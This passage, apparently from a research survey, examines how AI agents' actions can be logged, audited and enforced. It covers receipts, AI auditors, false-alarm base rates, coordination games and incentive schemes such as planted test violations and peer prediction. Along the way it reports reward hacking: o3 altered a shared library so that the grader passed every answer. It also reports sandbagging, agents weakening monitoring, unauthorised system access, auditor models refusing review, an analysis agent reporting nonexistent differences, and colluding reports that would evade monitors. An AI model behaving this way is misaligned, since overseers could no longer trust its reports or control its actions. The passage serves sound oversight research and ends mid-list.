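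A receipt must also belong to the claim it supports. Suppose A tells a manager that C approved invoice 17, and cites a genuine message in which C approved invoice 12. The message and A's log may both be authentic, but the message doesn't support A's claim. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, address this by computing one fingerprint over the claim, the exact passage it cites, the version of the source, and the steps the agent took to produce the claim. When they swapped these parts between receipts, their system detected 1,275 of 1,280 swaps. For attacks that moved a claim to the wrong context, the combined fingerprint exposed 99%, while a citation and a separate log exposed only 18%, or 23% if they shared a run number.

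Hu and colleagues found this check much faster than repeating the agent's run. For each run, it took 0.19 milliseconds to put the receipt into a standard form, 0.47 to verify it and 1.31 to check the stored records again, while repeating the run took about 17 seconds. They assume, however, that the software recording the run is trustworthy. A valid receipt also doesn't show that the cited passage supports the claim. In another test, the system rejected all 144 receipts with altered structure, but a simple word-matching method for judging support accepted all 16 claims designed to fool it.

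There is less evidence on how much time it takes to enforce permissions as well as record actions. *Mandato* (2026) proposes checking each agent action against a signed mandate, and gives a target for the added time rather than a measurement. In 95% of automatic decisions, the check should add no more than 5% of the typical time a tool takes to run. Another aim is to log every call even when parts of the system crash.

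The law is moving towards requiring records, but it doesn't yet settle all the questions they raise. According to Zhao, the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for some uses, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. In the United States, the AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. Fortune (2026) notes that the bill would not expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence across systems. A's log, C's approvals and the bank's statement could each meet such a requirement for records and still be impossible to match up.

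### How well can AI auditors read the record?

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditability, a property of a system, from auditing, the work of reconstructing what happened. Secure logs make a system auditable, but someone still has to do the auditing. Because a single transcript can contain millions of words, the auditor will increasingly be another AI model.

Hall and Thompson (2026) tested this in a pilot study, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, published in October. They used a METR dataset of transcripts of AI agents working on programming and research tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of these for misbehaviour, including *reward hacking*, where an agent cheats on a task, and *sandbagging*, where it hides its abilities. Hall and Thompson gave the transcripts to five models: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

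At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. To catch more, they had to raise more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors can be very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but do not seem suitable when catching nearly every case is very important.

Some cases were easy to catch because the agent described what it was doing. In one, OpenAI's o3 model found that it shared a software library with the program that graded it, and changed the library so every answer would pass. It explained the plan in its written reasoning, and all the auditors caught it. An agent that kept its intentions out of the transcript might be much harder to catch. The sandbagging cases are also somewhat artificial, since researchers typically produced them by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing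 this instruction from its reasoning.

Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson kept METR's original prompt so they could compare results, and suspect a different prompt would have worked. A designer would need to test for refusals, because a refusal provides no information about compliance.

Rereading long transcripts for each new rule also takes a lot of compute. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had one model read each transcript once and write a short "ledger" of what the agent did, without knowing which rules would matter. Another model then checked each rule using only the ledger. They tested this on 900 transcripts from three benchmarks, where a script determined the correct answers. They also tested it on transcripts of agents operating computers.

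The table below compares ledgers with full transcripts when the same 12-billion-parameter model reads them. AUC is the chance that the model rates a random violation as more suspicious than a random compliant transcript, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Tokens are roughly pieces of words, and the counts exclude those used to write the ledger.

| What the reader checked | AUC, ledger | AUC, transcript | Tokens, ledger | Tokens, transcript |
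|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant tasks: one forbidden action | 0.889 | 0.884 | 2,100 | 30,000 |
| Assistant tasks: several facts combined | 0.777 | 0.703 | 2,100 | 30,000 |
| Customer service: one forbidden action, described in plain words | 0.920 | 0.769 | 1,200 | 4,200 |
| Computer use: hidden sabotage | 0.770 | 0.896 | 2,100 | 17,000 |

For an assistant task, checking one rule with a ledger takes slightly more tokens than checking it with the transcript, but checking two or more rules takes fewer. These counts include the tokens used to write the ledger. With eight rules checked separately, the ledger takes about a fifth as many tokens as the transcript. This reduction may disappear if the reader can check all the rules at once.

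AUC can make a monitor look better than it would be in use. With false alarms limited to 10%, the ledger reader caught only 60% of violations of the rules that combine several facts. The same model caught 6% when it read the full transcripts, and a larger model with 31 billion parameters caught 45%.

Ledgers did worse when the evidence was in long computer outputs or depended on a message's content. They also often failed to record who acted. In one benchmark where both users and the agent could take actions, most of the ledger reader's false alarms on one rule came from confusing the two. This could be a serious problem in a deployment with many agents, where a ledger might list an unapproved payment without showing whether B or another agent made it.

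A ledger can also bring back the problem of incomplete records, because any fact the writer leaves out is missing from every later check. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore advise organisations to keep the original transcripts and have a person read them before making serious decisions. They did not test agents that try to mislead the writer.

METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and only six days on OpenAI's premises, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators noticed some of these errors only after some time and expect that others remain.

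The investigators also found that the analysts often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it deliberately misled them. They found no specific case of it lying. They still considered AI help indispensable, because people could not have analysed so much material in the time available.

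### Why most alarms can be false

An accurate auditor can still produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose it reviews 10,000 transcripts, of which 1% contain a violation. It detects 98% of violations and raises a false alarm on 5% of compliant transcripts:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts with a violation | 98 | 2 |
| 9,900 compliant transcripts | 495 | 9,405 |

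Only 98 of the 593 alarms (about 17%) are correct, so suspending an agent after every alarm would usually be a mistake. Missed violations are much less of a problem here, since a transcript without an alarm has only about a 0.02% chance of containing a violation.

The true share of violations varies greatly and is hard to measure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used AI judges on real transcripts of coding agents. The judges found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of 4,990 transcripts from one public dataset. The judges' errors may make this figure too high or too low. More serious incidents can be far rarer. A newsletter by the vendor Holistic AI (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The auditor in the example would probably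 catch all three but would also raise about 7,050 false alarms.

People then have to sort through the alarms. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) compares this with cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. Checking the 593 alarms at ten minutes each would take one person almost 100 hours.

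A second auditor could review the alarms first. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 96 true alarms and 25 false ones would remain, so around 80% would be correct. If it were a copy of the first auditor and made the same mistakes, all 593 would remain. A different model is therefore likely to be more useful as the second auditor, though it may share some of the first one's weaknesses.

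Checking in stages can also save money. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the first flagged. But violations the light check misses never reach the heavier one, so the light check has to miss very little.

Even an auditor with many false alarms can help estimate how common violations are, as Hall and Thompson suggest. If a share $a$ of transcripts raises an alarm, the auditor detects a share $d$ of violations, and its false-alarm rate is $q$, then the share of transcripts with a violation is

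$$\frac{a-q}{d-q}.$$

In the example, this gives $(0.0593-0.05)/(0.98-0.05)$, which is the correct 1%. But when violations are rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. A designer who believed this rate was 4.5% would get an estimate of about 1.5%, and one who believed it was 5.5% would get about 0.5%. To tell these false-alarm rates apart, people would need to check a large random sample of transcripts, including many that raised no alarm.

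## Why is it not enough that every agent saw the violation?

Some violations take more than one agent to stop. Suppose A and C must act together to suspend B, because A controls B's access to the codebase and C controls its approvals. If only one of them acts, B continues by the other route, and the agent that acted has delayed its own work without stopping B. Even if both have seen B make an unapproved payment, A will hesitate unless it expects C to act, and C's decision likewise depends on whether it expects A to act.

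### The coordinated attack problem

Computer scientists call this difficulty the coordinated attack problem. Two generals camp on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. If the first general sends "attack at dawn", he doesn't know whether the message arrived, so he waits for a confirmation. The second general then doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so he waits for a reply, and so on.

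Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough, even on a night when every messenger gets through. For A and C, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose a protocol guarantees that A and C either suspend B together or don't act at all, and that neither acts if no message arrives.
2. Take a run in which they do act, and consider the last message to arrive before that. Its sender acts without knowing whether it arrived.
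3. The sender would therefore also have acted if the message had been lost. Since the protocol guarantees joint action, the receiver would have acted too.
4. So they didn't need the last message. The same argument applies to the one before it, and to every earlier message.
5. A and C would therefore act without any messages, which contradicts the first step.

The only protocols that keep the guarantee are those under which nobody ever acts.

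*A computer scientist looks at game theory* traces the problem to two facts. The agents can't be sure of acting together unless their joint action is common knowledge, and unreliable messages can't make it common knowledge. Each message that arrives adds at most one level of "A knows that C knows", but common knowledge requires all the levels at once.

The second fact holds under two conditions. It must always be possible that no further messages will arrive, and an agent that receives nothing for a while must consider it possible that nobody else received anything either. Under these conditions, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages. For example, if all the agents can see the same clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. Halpern and Moses show that the result also holds if every message is certain to arrive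 but there is no limit on how long it can take.

If messages can get lost, no protocol can guarantee that both agents act at the same moment, or even that if one acts, the other eventually will. But A and C can make it very unlikely that only one of them acts. Suppose each message has a 10% chance of being lost, independently of the others. A sends C five copies of "suspend B at noon" and acts at noon whatever happens, while C acts if it receives at least one copy. A then acts alone only if all five copies are lost, and the chance of that is 0.001%.

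### Why more confirmations can make things worse

Having C confirm that it got the message could make this plan worse. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that confirmations can prevent agents from coordinating at all, even if messages are almost never lost.

Suppose A alone sees the violation. Its software sends C a message, C's software confirms it automatically, A's software confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, so the exchange lasts for 100 messages on average. A and C can each see how many messages they received, and then decide separately whether to act. Let $g$ be what each gains if they suspend B together, $\ell$ the cost of acting alone, and $q$ the chance that the other acts. Acting is worthwhile if

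$$q\,g > (1-q)\,\ell, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > \frac{\ell}{g+\ell}.$$

Suppose an agent loses at least as much by acting alone as it gains by acting with the other, so $q$ has to be above 50%. Neither agent acts when there is no violation.

If C receives no message, there was almost certainly no violation, so C doesn't act. If A sends its first message and gets no confirmation, either the message was lost (a 1% chance) or it arrived and the confirmation was lost (0.99 × 1%, or 0.99%). The first is slightly more likely, so A gives C only a 49.75% chance of having heard about the violation, which isn't enough for A to act.

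Next, suppose C received the first message but nothing after it. Either C's confirmation was lost, in which case A won't act, or A's next message was lost. A lost confirmation is again slightly more likely, so C doesn't act either. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. A and C never suspend B, even when both know about the violation, each knows that the other knows, and so on to almost any depth.

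Without confirmations, A would have been 99% sure that C received the message, and both would have acted. Confirmations lead A to expect a reply, so A has to treat a missing one as evidence that C didn't get the message. The agents also can't agree to ignore the confirmations, because A would have a reason to break the agreement if it got no reply.

The argument assumes that each agent is certain that the other reasons this way, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on. If A instead believes that C acts on any message it receives, A will act as soon as it gets one confirmation. Language-model agents may well behave more like this.

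*Faulty Communication* finds that the problem persists when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players hold public meetings but never all meet together. Telling everyone in the same way does help. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players, rather than one of them informing the other. The players can then coordinate without common knowledge if messages fail rarely enough for the payoffs at stake.

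### What A's own signal says about C

So far, A could be sure of what it saw. Now suppose B breaks the rule in 5% of rounds, and A and C each have a detector that alerts only its owner. A detector catches 90% of violations and raises a false alarm in 5% of compliant rounds, and the two make their mistakes independently. In 10,000 rounds, A's detector will go off about 925 times:

| When A gets a signal | C gets one too | C gets none |
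|---|---|---|
| B broke the rule | 405 | 45 |
| B complied | 24 | 451 |

C also gets a signal in 429 of these 925 rounds, so A should put the chance that C got one at about 46%. The chance is this low, even though the detectors catch 90% of violations, because violations are rare and about half of A's signals are false alarms that C is unlikely to share. If B broke the rule in half of all rounds, the chance would be 86%. Even if A were certain that B broke the rule, it could only be 90% sure that C had noticed.

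To decide whether to act, A also has to consider that B may be innocent. Let $w$ be the cost to A of wrongly suspending B together with C. If C acts exactly when it gets a signal, A should act on its own signal if

$$0.438\,g - 0.026\,w > 0.536\,\ell.$$

The three numbers are the chances that B is guilty and C acts, that B is innocent and C acts, and that A acts alone. If $g$, $w$ and $\ell$ are all 10 credits, A loses 1.2 credits on average by acting. With $g$ and $w$ still at 10, acting is worthwhile only if $\ell$, the loss from acting alone, is less than about 7.7 credits. Even then, A should act only if it expects C to act, and if each expects the other to do nothing, neither has a reason to act.

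Now compare a detector of the same quality that writes its signal to a log, which both agents read before they act. Neither needs to fear acting alone, but each signal is still slightly more likely to be a false alarm than not. It is much better for both agents to write their own signals to the log and act only if there are two:

| A's evidence | Chance that B broke the rule | Chance that C has the same evidence | Average result of acting, in credits |
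|---|---|---|---|
| its own private signal | 49% | 46% | −1.2 |
| one signal in the log | 49% | 100% | −0.3 |
| two independent signals in the log | 94% | 100% | +8.9 |

The price is that they miss the 19% of violations that only one detector catches, or neither.

A designer can also remove the risk of acting alone. Suppose A and C vote in secret, and a program suspends B only if it receives both votes. If only one agent votes, it loses nothing, so $\ell$ is zero and voting on a private signal gains 4.1 credits on average. The agents don't need to know anything about each other's votes, because the program alone carries out the suspension. But they have to rely on the program, and B may find one program easier to attack than two agents.

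### Punishment over many rounds

Agents that work together for a long time can enforce rules without a program, by making future cooperation depend on present cooperation. Economists study this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly. They call monitoring *public* if all the players see the same signal of what happened, and *private* if each sees only its own signal. The difference matters even if the private signals nearly always agree.

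Suppose A and C are each supposed to check B's payments every day, and neither can see whether the other does. If both check, each gains 2. If only one checks, the one that checks loses 1 and the other gains 3. If neither checks, both get 0. So on any single day, each does better by not checking, whatever the other does. Every evening, a report rates the day's payments as good or bad. The chance of a good report is $p = 90\%$ if both checked, $q = 50\%$ if only one did, and $r = 30\%$ if neither did.

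If both read the same report, they can use a strategy called *grim trigger*, which is to check every day until the first bad report and then never again. Skipping a check gains 1 today but makes it more likely that cooperation ends. Mailath and Morris (2005), in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, give the condition under which the threat works:

$$\delta > \frac{1}{3p-2q},$$

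where $\delta$ is the weight that the agents give to tomorrow's payoffs relative to today's. In the example, $\delta$ has to be above 0.59.

Now suppose each agent receives its own copy of the report, and the copies occasionally differ. When A gets a bad report, it stops checking, as the strategy requires. There is a small chance, say 1%, that C's copy was good and C is still checking. If A's next reports are all good, each one raises A's estimate of that chance, because a good report is more likely if C is still checking (50%) than if C has stopped too (30%). The estimate is about 60% after ten good reports and about 95% after fifteen. At some point, A would do better to start checking again than to carry out the punishment the strategy prescribes, because C probably never stopped.

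This happens no matter how rarely the copies differ, as long as $q$ is greater than $r$. If $q$ is less than $r$, good reports after A has stopped suggest that C has stopped too, and grim trigger still works. But even then, grim trigger can fail if the agents' signals contain more detail. A might get two kinds of good report, one of which is more common when C is still checking. A long run of that kind would again convince A that C never stopped. Language-model agents observe long texts, which probably contain plenty of such detail.

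Being more forgiving doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each agent stops only after its second bad report. If A gets its first bad report after a long run of good ones, it is supposed to keep checking. But in that time, C has probably had a bad report that A didn't see. Today's bad report would then be C's second, so A expects C to stop and has no reason to go on.

*Bounded recall*, where an agent's behaviour depends only on a fixed number of recent signals, does survive. For example, A and C might check today only if yesterday's report was good. With the numbers above and a shared report, neither gains by breaking this rule if $\delta$ is above 0.71. If the copies differ on Monday, A checks on Tuesday and C doesn't, but on Wednesday both follow Tuesday's report, which is probably the same for both. A disagreement usually lasts a day, whereas under grim trigger its effects can last forever.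 Bounded recall also does better in the long run, because the agents check on about 75% of days. Under grim trigger with a shared report, they stop for good after ten days on average, although neither has done anything wrong.

Mailath and Morris prove that bounded recall works under these conditions:

- With public monitoring, every signal is possible whatever the players do.
- Each player would strictly lose by departing from the strategy.
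- The private signals are close enough to public ones. How close they have to be depends on the strategy.

They also prove a converse for strategies that have finitely many states and let early signals affect behaviour indefinitely. If private signals are varied enough, such strategies stop being equilibria, no matter how close the signals are to public, because some player would gain by departing from them.

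Mailath and Morris note that some versions of this game lose most of their cooperative payoffs if the players use symmetric strategies with bounded recall. But *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* (Mailath and Olszewski, 2008) shows that the folk theorem still holds with bounded recall if the players can observe each other's actions perfectly. This theorem says, roughly, that patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

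Another solution is for A and C to tell each other what their reports were. The announcements then form a public history on which the agents can base punishments. In 1998, Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, proved that sufficiently patient players can restore cooperation through public announcements if their signals make cheating statistically detectable. Kandori and Matsushima's main result also requires at least three players, because the others' signals have to indicate which of two suspects cheated. Compte assumes that the players' signals are independent, given what everyone did. His players wait several rounds before announcing their observations, which reduces the losses from mistaken punishments.

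Communication helps only if the agents have a reason to be honest. If announcing a bad report would end an arrangement that benefits A, A may announce a good one instead. One remedy is to make A's punishment depend only on what others announce.

### Learning from minor rules whether others enforce

Even with a public log, A may not know whether C is the kind of agent that enforces rules. If serious violations are rare, A has few chances to find out, and a mistake can have serious consequences. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) propose that otherwise pointless rules can solve this problem. They call a rule *important* if following it directly benefits someone else, and *silly* if it doesn't, such as a dress code. In A's deployment, a silly rule might be that every log entry must start with the date. If C rejects an entry without one, A gets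 some evidence that C enforces rules, at almost no risk.

In the model, some members of a group are punishers and the rest never punish. In each interaction, an outsider who could break a rule meets two members, a potential victim and a bystander. The outsider complies if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 from compliance and loses 1 from a violation, but if it is silly, neither affects the victim. Punishers also lose a small amount in every interaction because they show that they will punish.

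The members know the rules but not how many of them are punishers, so they estimate that number from what they see. They can leave at any time for a payoff of zero. If costs are negligible, staying is worthwhile when more than half of the members are punishers. Silly interactions come on top of the important ones, so a group in which 90% of interactions are silly has ten interactions in total for every important one.

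Suppose two members both think that 60% of the group are punishers, but the first bases this on the equivalent of 50 observations and the second on only 2. If each then meets one bystander who doesn't punish, the first lowers its estimate to 59%, while the second lowers it to 40% and may leave the group. With silly rules, the second could collect more evidence before the next important interaction.

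Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 agents for each setting, and found that the value of silly rules depended on what the agents already knew:

- *Confident agents.* When 60% were punishers and the agents had good evidence of this, silly rules only added costs. Groups with more of them shrank and collapsed more often.
- *A false scare.* When 60% were still punishers but the agents had lost confidence in their estimate, cheap silly rules helped groups survive. About 75% of the groups with 90% silly interactions still existed after 250 important interactions per agent, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised.
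- *A real decline.* When only 40% were punishers, staying in the group was a mistake. Groups with many cheap silly rules collapsed after only a few important interactions, while the others took much longer.

Punishers must lose very little per interaction. If they lose 0.02 each time and 90% of interactions involve silly rules, they lose 0.2 for every important interaction. With 60% punishers, a member gains only 0.1 on average from an important interaction, since it is the victim half of the time. Punishers therefore lose more than they gain from membership, and in the simulations such groups soon collapsed. Without silly rules, punishers would lose only 0.02 per important interaction.

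A more serious problem is that the model assumes the same agents enforce both kinds of rule. C might reject badly formatted entries because doing so is easy, but never risk suspending B. Suppose 60% of agents enforce all rules, 20% enforce only minor ones and 20% enforce none. When A sees C enforce a minor rule, the chance that C also enforces important ones rises from 60% to 75%. Seeing C enforce more minor rules doesn't raise it further. An agent could also enforce minor rules in public to appear more reliable than it is. A designer would therefore need to check whether agents that enforce formatting rules also act on serious violations.

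*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. *Reading the Room* (2026) also uses arbitrary rules, 48 in total, to test whether language models can learn a community's rules by watching what it enforces. Because the rules are unlikely to appear in the training data, a model that follows them must have learned them from the community.

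### Deadlines and high degrees of belief

Strictly speaking, even a log entry isn't common knowledge if the agents read it at slightly different times. Suppose C sends A a message that arrives either immediately or after one second. C has to wait a second to be sure that A has it. A doesn't know when C sent it, so A has to wait another second to be sure that C is sure. Each further level of knowing what the other knows takes another second, so they never reach common knowledge, even though no message is lost.

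A deadline avoids most of the problem. Suppose messages take at most 30 seconds and the agents' clocks differ by at most 2 seconds. At 16:00, C writes, "It is 16:00 on my clock. Suspend B at 16:01." When A's clock shows 16:01, A knows about the plan, and knows that C will know that A knows when C's own clock shows 16:01, and so on. Halpern and Moses call this *timestamped common knowledge*. The agents act within 2 seconds of each other, which is good enough unless B can do serious damage in that time. What agents can guarantee depends on the messages and clocks:

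| Messages and clocks | What the agents can guarantee |
|---|---|
| messages arrive within a known time, and clocks agree exactly | both act at the same moment |
| messages arrive within a known time, and clocks differ slightly | both act within a short interval |
| messages always arrive, but may take any length of time | if one acts, the other eventually does |
| messages may get lost | nothing, though joint action can be very likely |

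When messages may get lost, the agents need a weaker standard that allows for chance, like the one the economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed in 1989. They call an event *$p$-evident* if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least $p$. Everyone then also gives a probability of at least $p$ to everyone else doing so, and so on indefinitely. This is called *common $p$-belief*, and common knowledge is similar to the case where $p$ is 100%.

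Suppose A and C each have a 99% chance of reading a log entry before noon, independently of each other. If both have read it, each is 99% sure that the other has too, so "both have read the entry" is 99%-evident. Suspending B at noon is then worthwhile unless the loss from acting alone is more than 99 times the gain from acting together. With private detectors, "both got a signal" was only 46%-evident. In the email game, "C received A's first message" was only 49.75%-evident, because A might get no confirmation. The hundred confirmations that usually followed didn't raise this figure.

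Common $p$-belief also explains what Mailath and Morris mean by "almost public". Private signals are almost public if, whenever all players receive matching signals, each player is nearly certain that the others' signals match its own.

A high degree of common belief is harder to reach with more agents. If ten agents must all act, and each has a 99% chance of reading the entry, an agent that has read it can be only 91% confident that the other nine have too. It should act only if the harm from a failed attempt is less than about 10.6 times the benefit of success, compared with 99 times when there are two agents. If any five of the ten are enough to suspend B, the chance that too few have read the entry is practically zero.

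## What makes agents report each other truthfully?

Pooling what A and C saw helps only if both looked and both tell the truth. Checking B's payments takes effort, and most of the benefit of catching a violation goes to others, so each agent would rather leave the work to someone else. An agent may also lie, for instance to get a rival suspended.

Simple payments don't solve these problems. Suppose an overseer pays A to check whether C approved B's payments. A bonus for reporting violations would tempt A to report them without checking, and a bonus for clean reports would tempt it to report no violations, as *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010) points out for a similar case. If A earns the same whatever it reports, it has no reason to lie, but it has no reason to check either.

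### Paying only for proven violations

A bonus for reporting violations can work if the monitor has to prove each one. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, design such a scheme for agents that post content on a website, where the rules forbid things like abusive comments. They assume that a monitor who checks a post always notices a violation, and that others can verify the monitor's evidence almost instantly, so a monitor can't invent a violation.

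They begin with accidental violations. A share $b$ of posts breaks the rule without the author knowing. The agents pay each other in tokens:

1. An agent that wants to post gives one token to a randomly chosen agent whose balance is below a fixed maximum.
2. Every agent with fewer than $k$ tokens volunteers to check the post, and a random draw selects one of them.
3. If the post complies, it appears on the website and the monitor earns nothing.
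4. If the post breaks the rule, it doesn't appear, and a randomly chosen agent with at least $1/b$ tokens pays the monitor $1/b$ tokens.

If 20% of posts break the rule, the reward is five tokens, so a check earns one token on average, which is the price of a post. Because the agents pay each other, the total number of tokens never changes. If a central bank paid the rewards instead, a run of luck could create so many tokens that nobody would need to volunteer, or leave so few that agents often couldn't afford to post.

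Tokens are useful only for posting. An agent with few tokens might run out before it next wants to post, so earning more is worth the effort of checking. An agent with many won't need another for a long time, so it stops volunteering. Alechina and colleagues prove that with enough sufficiently patient agents, volunteering only when holding fewer than $k$ tokens is an approximate equilibrium for some $k$ above zero. This means that no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by doing something else while the others follow this strategy. Monitors then check every post, and no violation appears. Nobody volunteering is also an equilibrium, so the designer should announce which strategy it wants the agents to follow.

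Perfect enforcement is impossible if agents break the rule deliberately. If monitors caught every forbidden post, nobody would submit one. Monitors would then never earn a reward, so they would only pretend to check, and agents could profit from forbidden posts again.

Alechina and colleagues therefore aim to keep violations rare. Suppose a permitted post is worth 1 to its author and a forbidden one is worth $\kappa = 4$. After an agent submits a post, the system has it checked with probability $1 - 1/\kappa$, or 75%. A forbidden post gets through a quarter of the time, so it is also worth 1 on average, and agents gain nothing by breaking the rule.

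The designer also chooses a tolerable share of forbidden posts, say 1%, and sets the reward at 100 tokens, so that a check again earns one token on average. If the share rises to 2%, the system checks 87.5% of posts, and agents no longer gain by breaking the rule. If the share falls to 0.5%, the system checks only 50%, and agents gain by breaking the rule again. In equilibrium, agents break the rule in 1% of their posts, and a quarter of those forbidden posts appear. The designer has to tolerate some violations because without them nobody would have a reason to check.

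In simulations with 1,000 agents, 2,000 tokens, $k = 5$ and $b = 20\%$, the token distribution stayed very close to the prediction for a million rounds. Even when every agent started with either no tokens or nine, the distribution came close to the prediction within about five rounds per agent. With only 100 agents, the largest deviation was about ten times as big, which may still be tolerable. In a variant where five agents each paid one token towards a reward, more agents ended up without tokens, but no agent lost five at once.

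These simulations show that the tokens stay well distributed if agents follow the threshold strategy. They provide no evidence that agents would choose this strategy, since the simulated agents had no alternative.

The scheme does resist some obvious tricks. Newcomers start with no tokens, so an agent gains nothing by spending all its tokens and rejoining under a new name. Random selection also makes it unprofitable for two agents to agree that one will break the rule so the other can collect the reward, because they are as likely to pay the reward as to receive it. The token records are more vulnerable. If all agents record everyone's balance and the system stops when two records disagree, a single malicious agent can shut it down. Alechina and colleagues suggest preventing this with a protocol for byzantine agents, which works if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious.

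### Testing the monitor with planted violations

Often, an overseer can verify A's report only by repeating the work. Rahman's solution is to plant violations. In his example, a restaurant owner, Ann, pays Bob to check every night whether the money in the till matches the bills. Some nights, Ann secretly takes money out. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will get him paid.

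In the payment example, the overseer could secretly ask B to make an unapproved payment to an account that the overseer owns. Suppose it does this in 10% of rounds, and checking costs A 1 credit. The overseer pays A 20 credits for reporting a violation in a test round, and 2.22 credits for reporting compliance in an ordinary round. If B otherwise follows the rule, A can expect the following:

| What A does | Pay in a test round | Pay in an ordinary round | Average, minus the cost of checking |
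|---|---|---|---|
| checks and reports what it finds | 20 | 2.22 | 3 |
| always reports a violation, without checking | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| always reports compliance, without checking | 0 | 2.22 | 2 |

These payments are twice as large as the ones in Rahman's own example, which leave the monitor exactly indifferent between checking and guessing.

Under this scheme, A earns nothing for reporting a real violation, because the overseer didn't request the violation. But A can't tell a real violation from one requested as a test. Suppose B also breaks the rule in 5% of ordinary rounds. When A sees a violation, there is a 69% chance that it is a test, so A earns an average of 13.8 credits by reporting it and 0.7 by covering it up. A therefore reports it, and the overseer learns that B broke the rule because it hadn't requested a violation in that round.

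Many organisations already use such tests. Rahman mentions airport screeners whose computers sometimes show images of bombs that aren't there, and police departments that dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they would hand them in.

Rahman argues that the overseer doesn't need another monitor, and then a monitor for that one, in case A finds a shortcut. If the shortcut would change A's reports in some situation, the overseer can create that situation as a test. If it wouldn't change them in any situation, A's reports are as informative as before, and the overseer needn't worry about how A produced them.

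The scheme has two main weaknesses. The payments grow as tests become rarer. If only 1% of rounds were tests, the overseer would have to pay 200 credits for each violation that A reported in a test. The tests also have to stay secret. If B tells A what the overseer asked for, A can collect its pay without checking. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers a chain of self-interested monitors in which each checks the one before it and neighbours can make corrupt deals. He finds that monitoring becomes impossible if rewards and punishments are limited.

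### Scoring one report against another

An overseer that can't plant violations could compare A's reports with those of another agent, C. But rewarding the agents simply for agreeing discourages reports of rare events. With the private detectors from the earlier example, if A gets a signal, the chance that C got one too is 46%. So even if C is honest, A is more likely to match C's report by denying its own signal.

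*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) solves this with a method called peer prediction. The overseer treats A's report as a prediction of C's. The overseer calculates a 46% chance that C will report a signal if A reports one, and a 5.5% chance if A reports no signal. A's score is the logarithm of the probability that its report gave to what C actually reported. Scores are negative, and the more probable C's report was, the closer A's score is to zero.

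If C reports honestly, A's average scores are:

| What A observed | A reports a signal | A reports no signal |
|---|---|---|
| a signal | −0.69 | −1.38 |
| no signal | −0.63 | −0.21 |

A does best by telling the truth in both cases. It doesn't have to calculate anything itself, as long as it trusts the overseer to calculate correctly. Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium whenever different observations imply different probabilities for the other agent's report. The overseer has to know these probabilities, for instance from past data.

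Larger payments can also make checking worthwhile. If A never looks at its detector, it does best by always reporting no signal, for an average score of −0.32. If it looks and reports honestly, it averages −0.26. So if looking costs 1 credit, each point has to be worth at least 16 credits.

The main weakness is that honesty is the best response only if the other agent is honest. If A and C both report "no signal" every time, each scores −0.06, which is better than the −0.26 they would get by being honest. Neither could gain by being the only one to report a signal. This would be bad for a monitor, because the reports would look just like perfect compliance. Copies of one model might settle on the same uninformative answer even without communicating.

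Miller and colleagues also assume that agents care about their reports only because of the payments. That's reasonable for film ratings, but if A gains a lot from B's removal, it may falsely accuse B even if it gets a bad score for doing so.

### False reports as a weapon

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what language-model agents do when they compete and can get each other removed. They used three simulated environments:

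- *Social media marketing.* Between 16 and 64 agents advertise products, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourite posts. The rules forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
- *Chatbot competition.* Between 16 and 64 agents compete in pairs to answer a user's request, and five simulated users vote for the better answer. The rules forbid harmful content and privacy violations.
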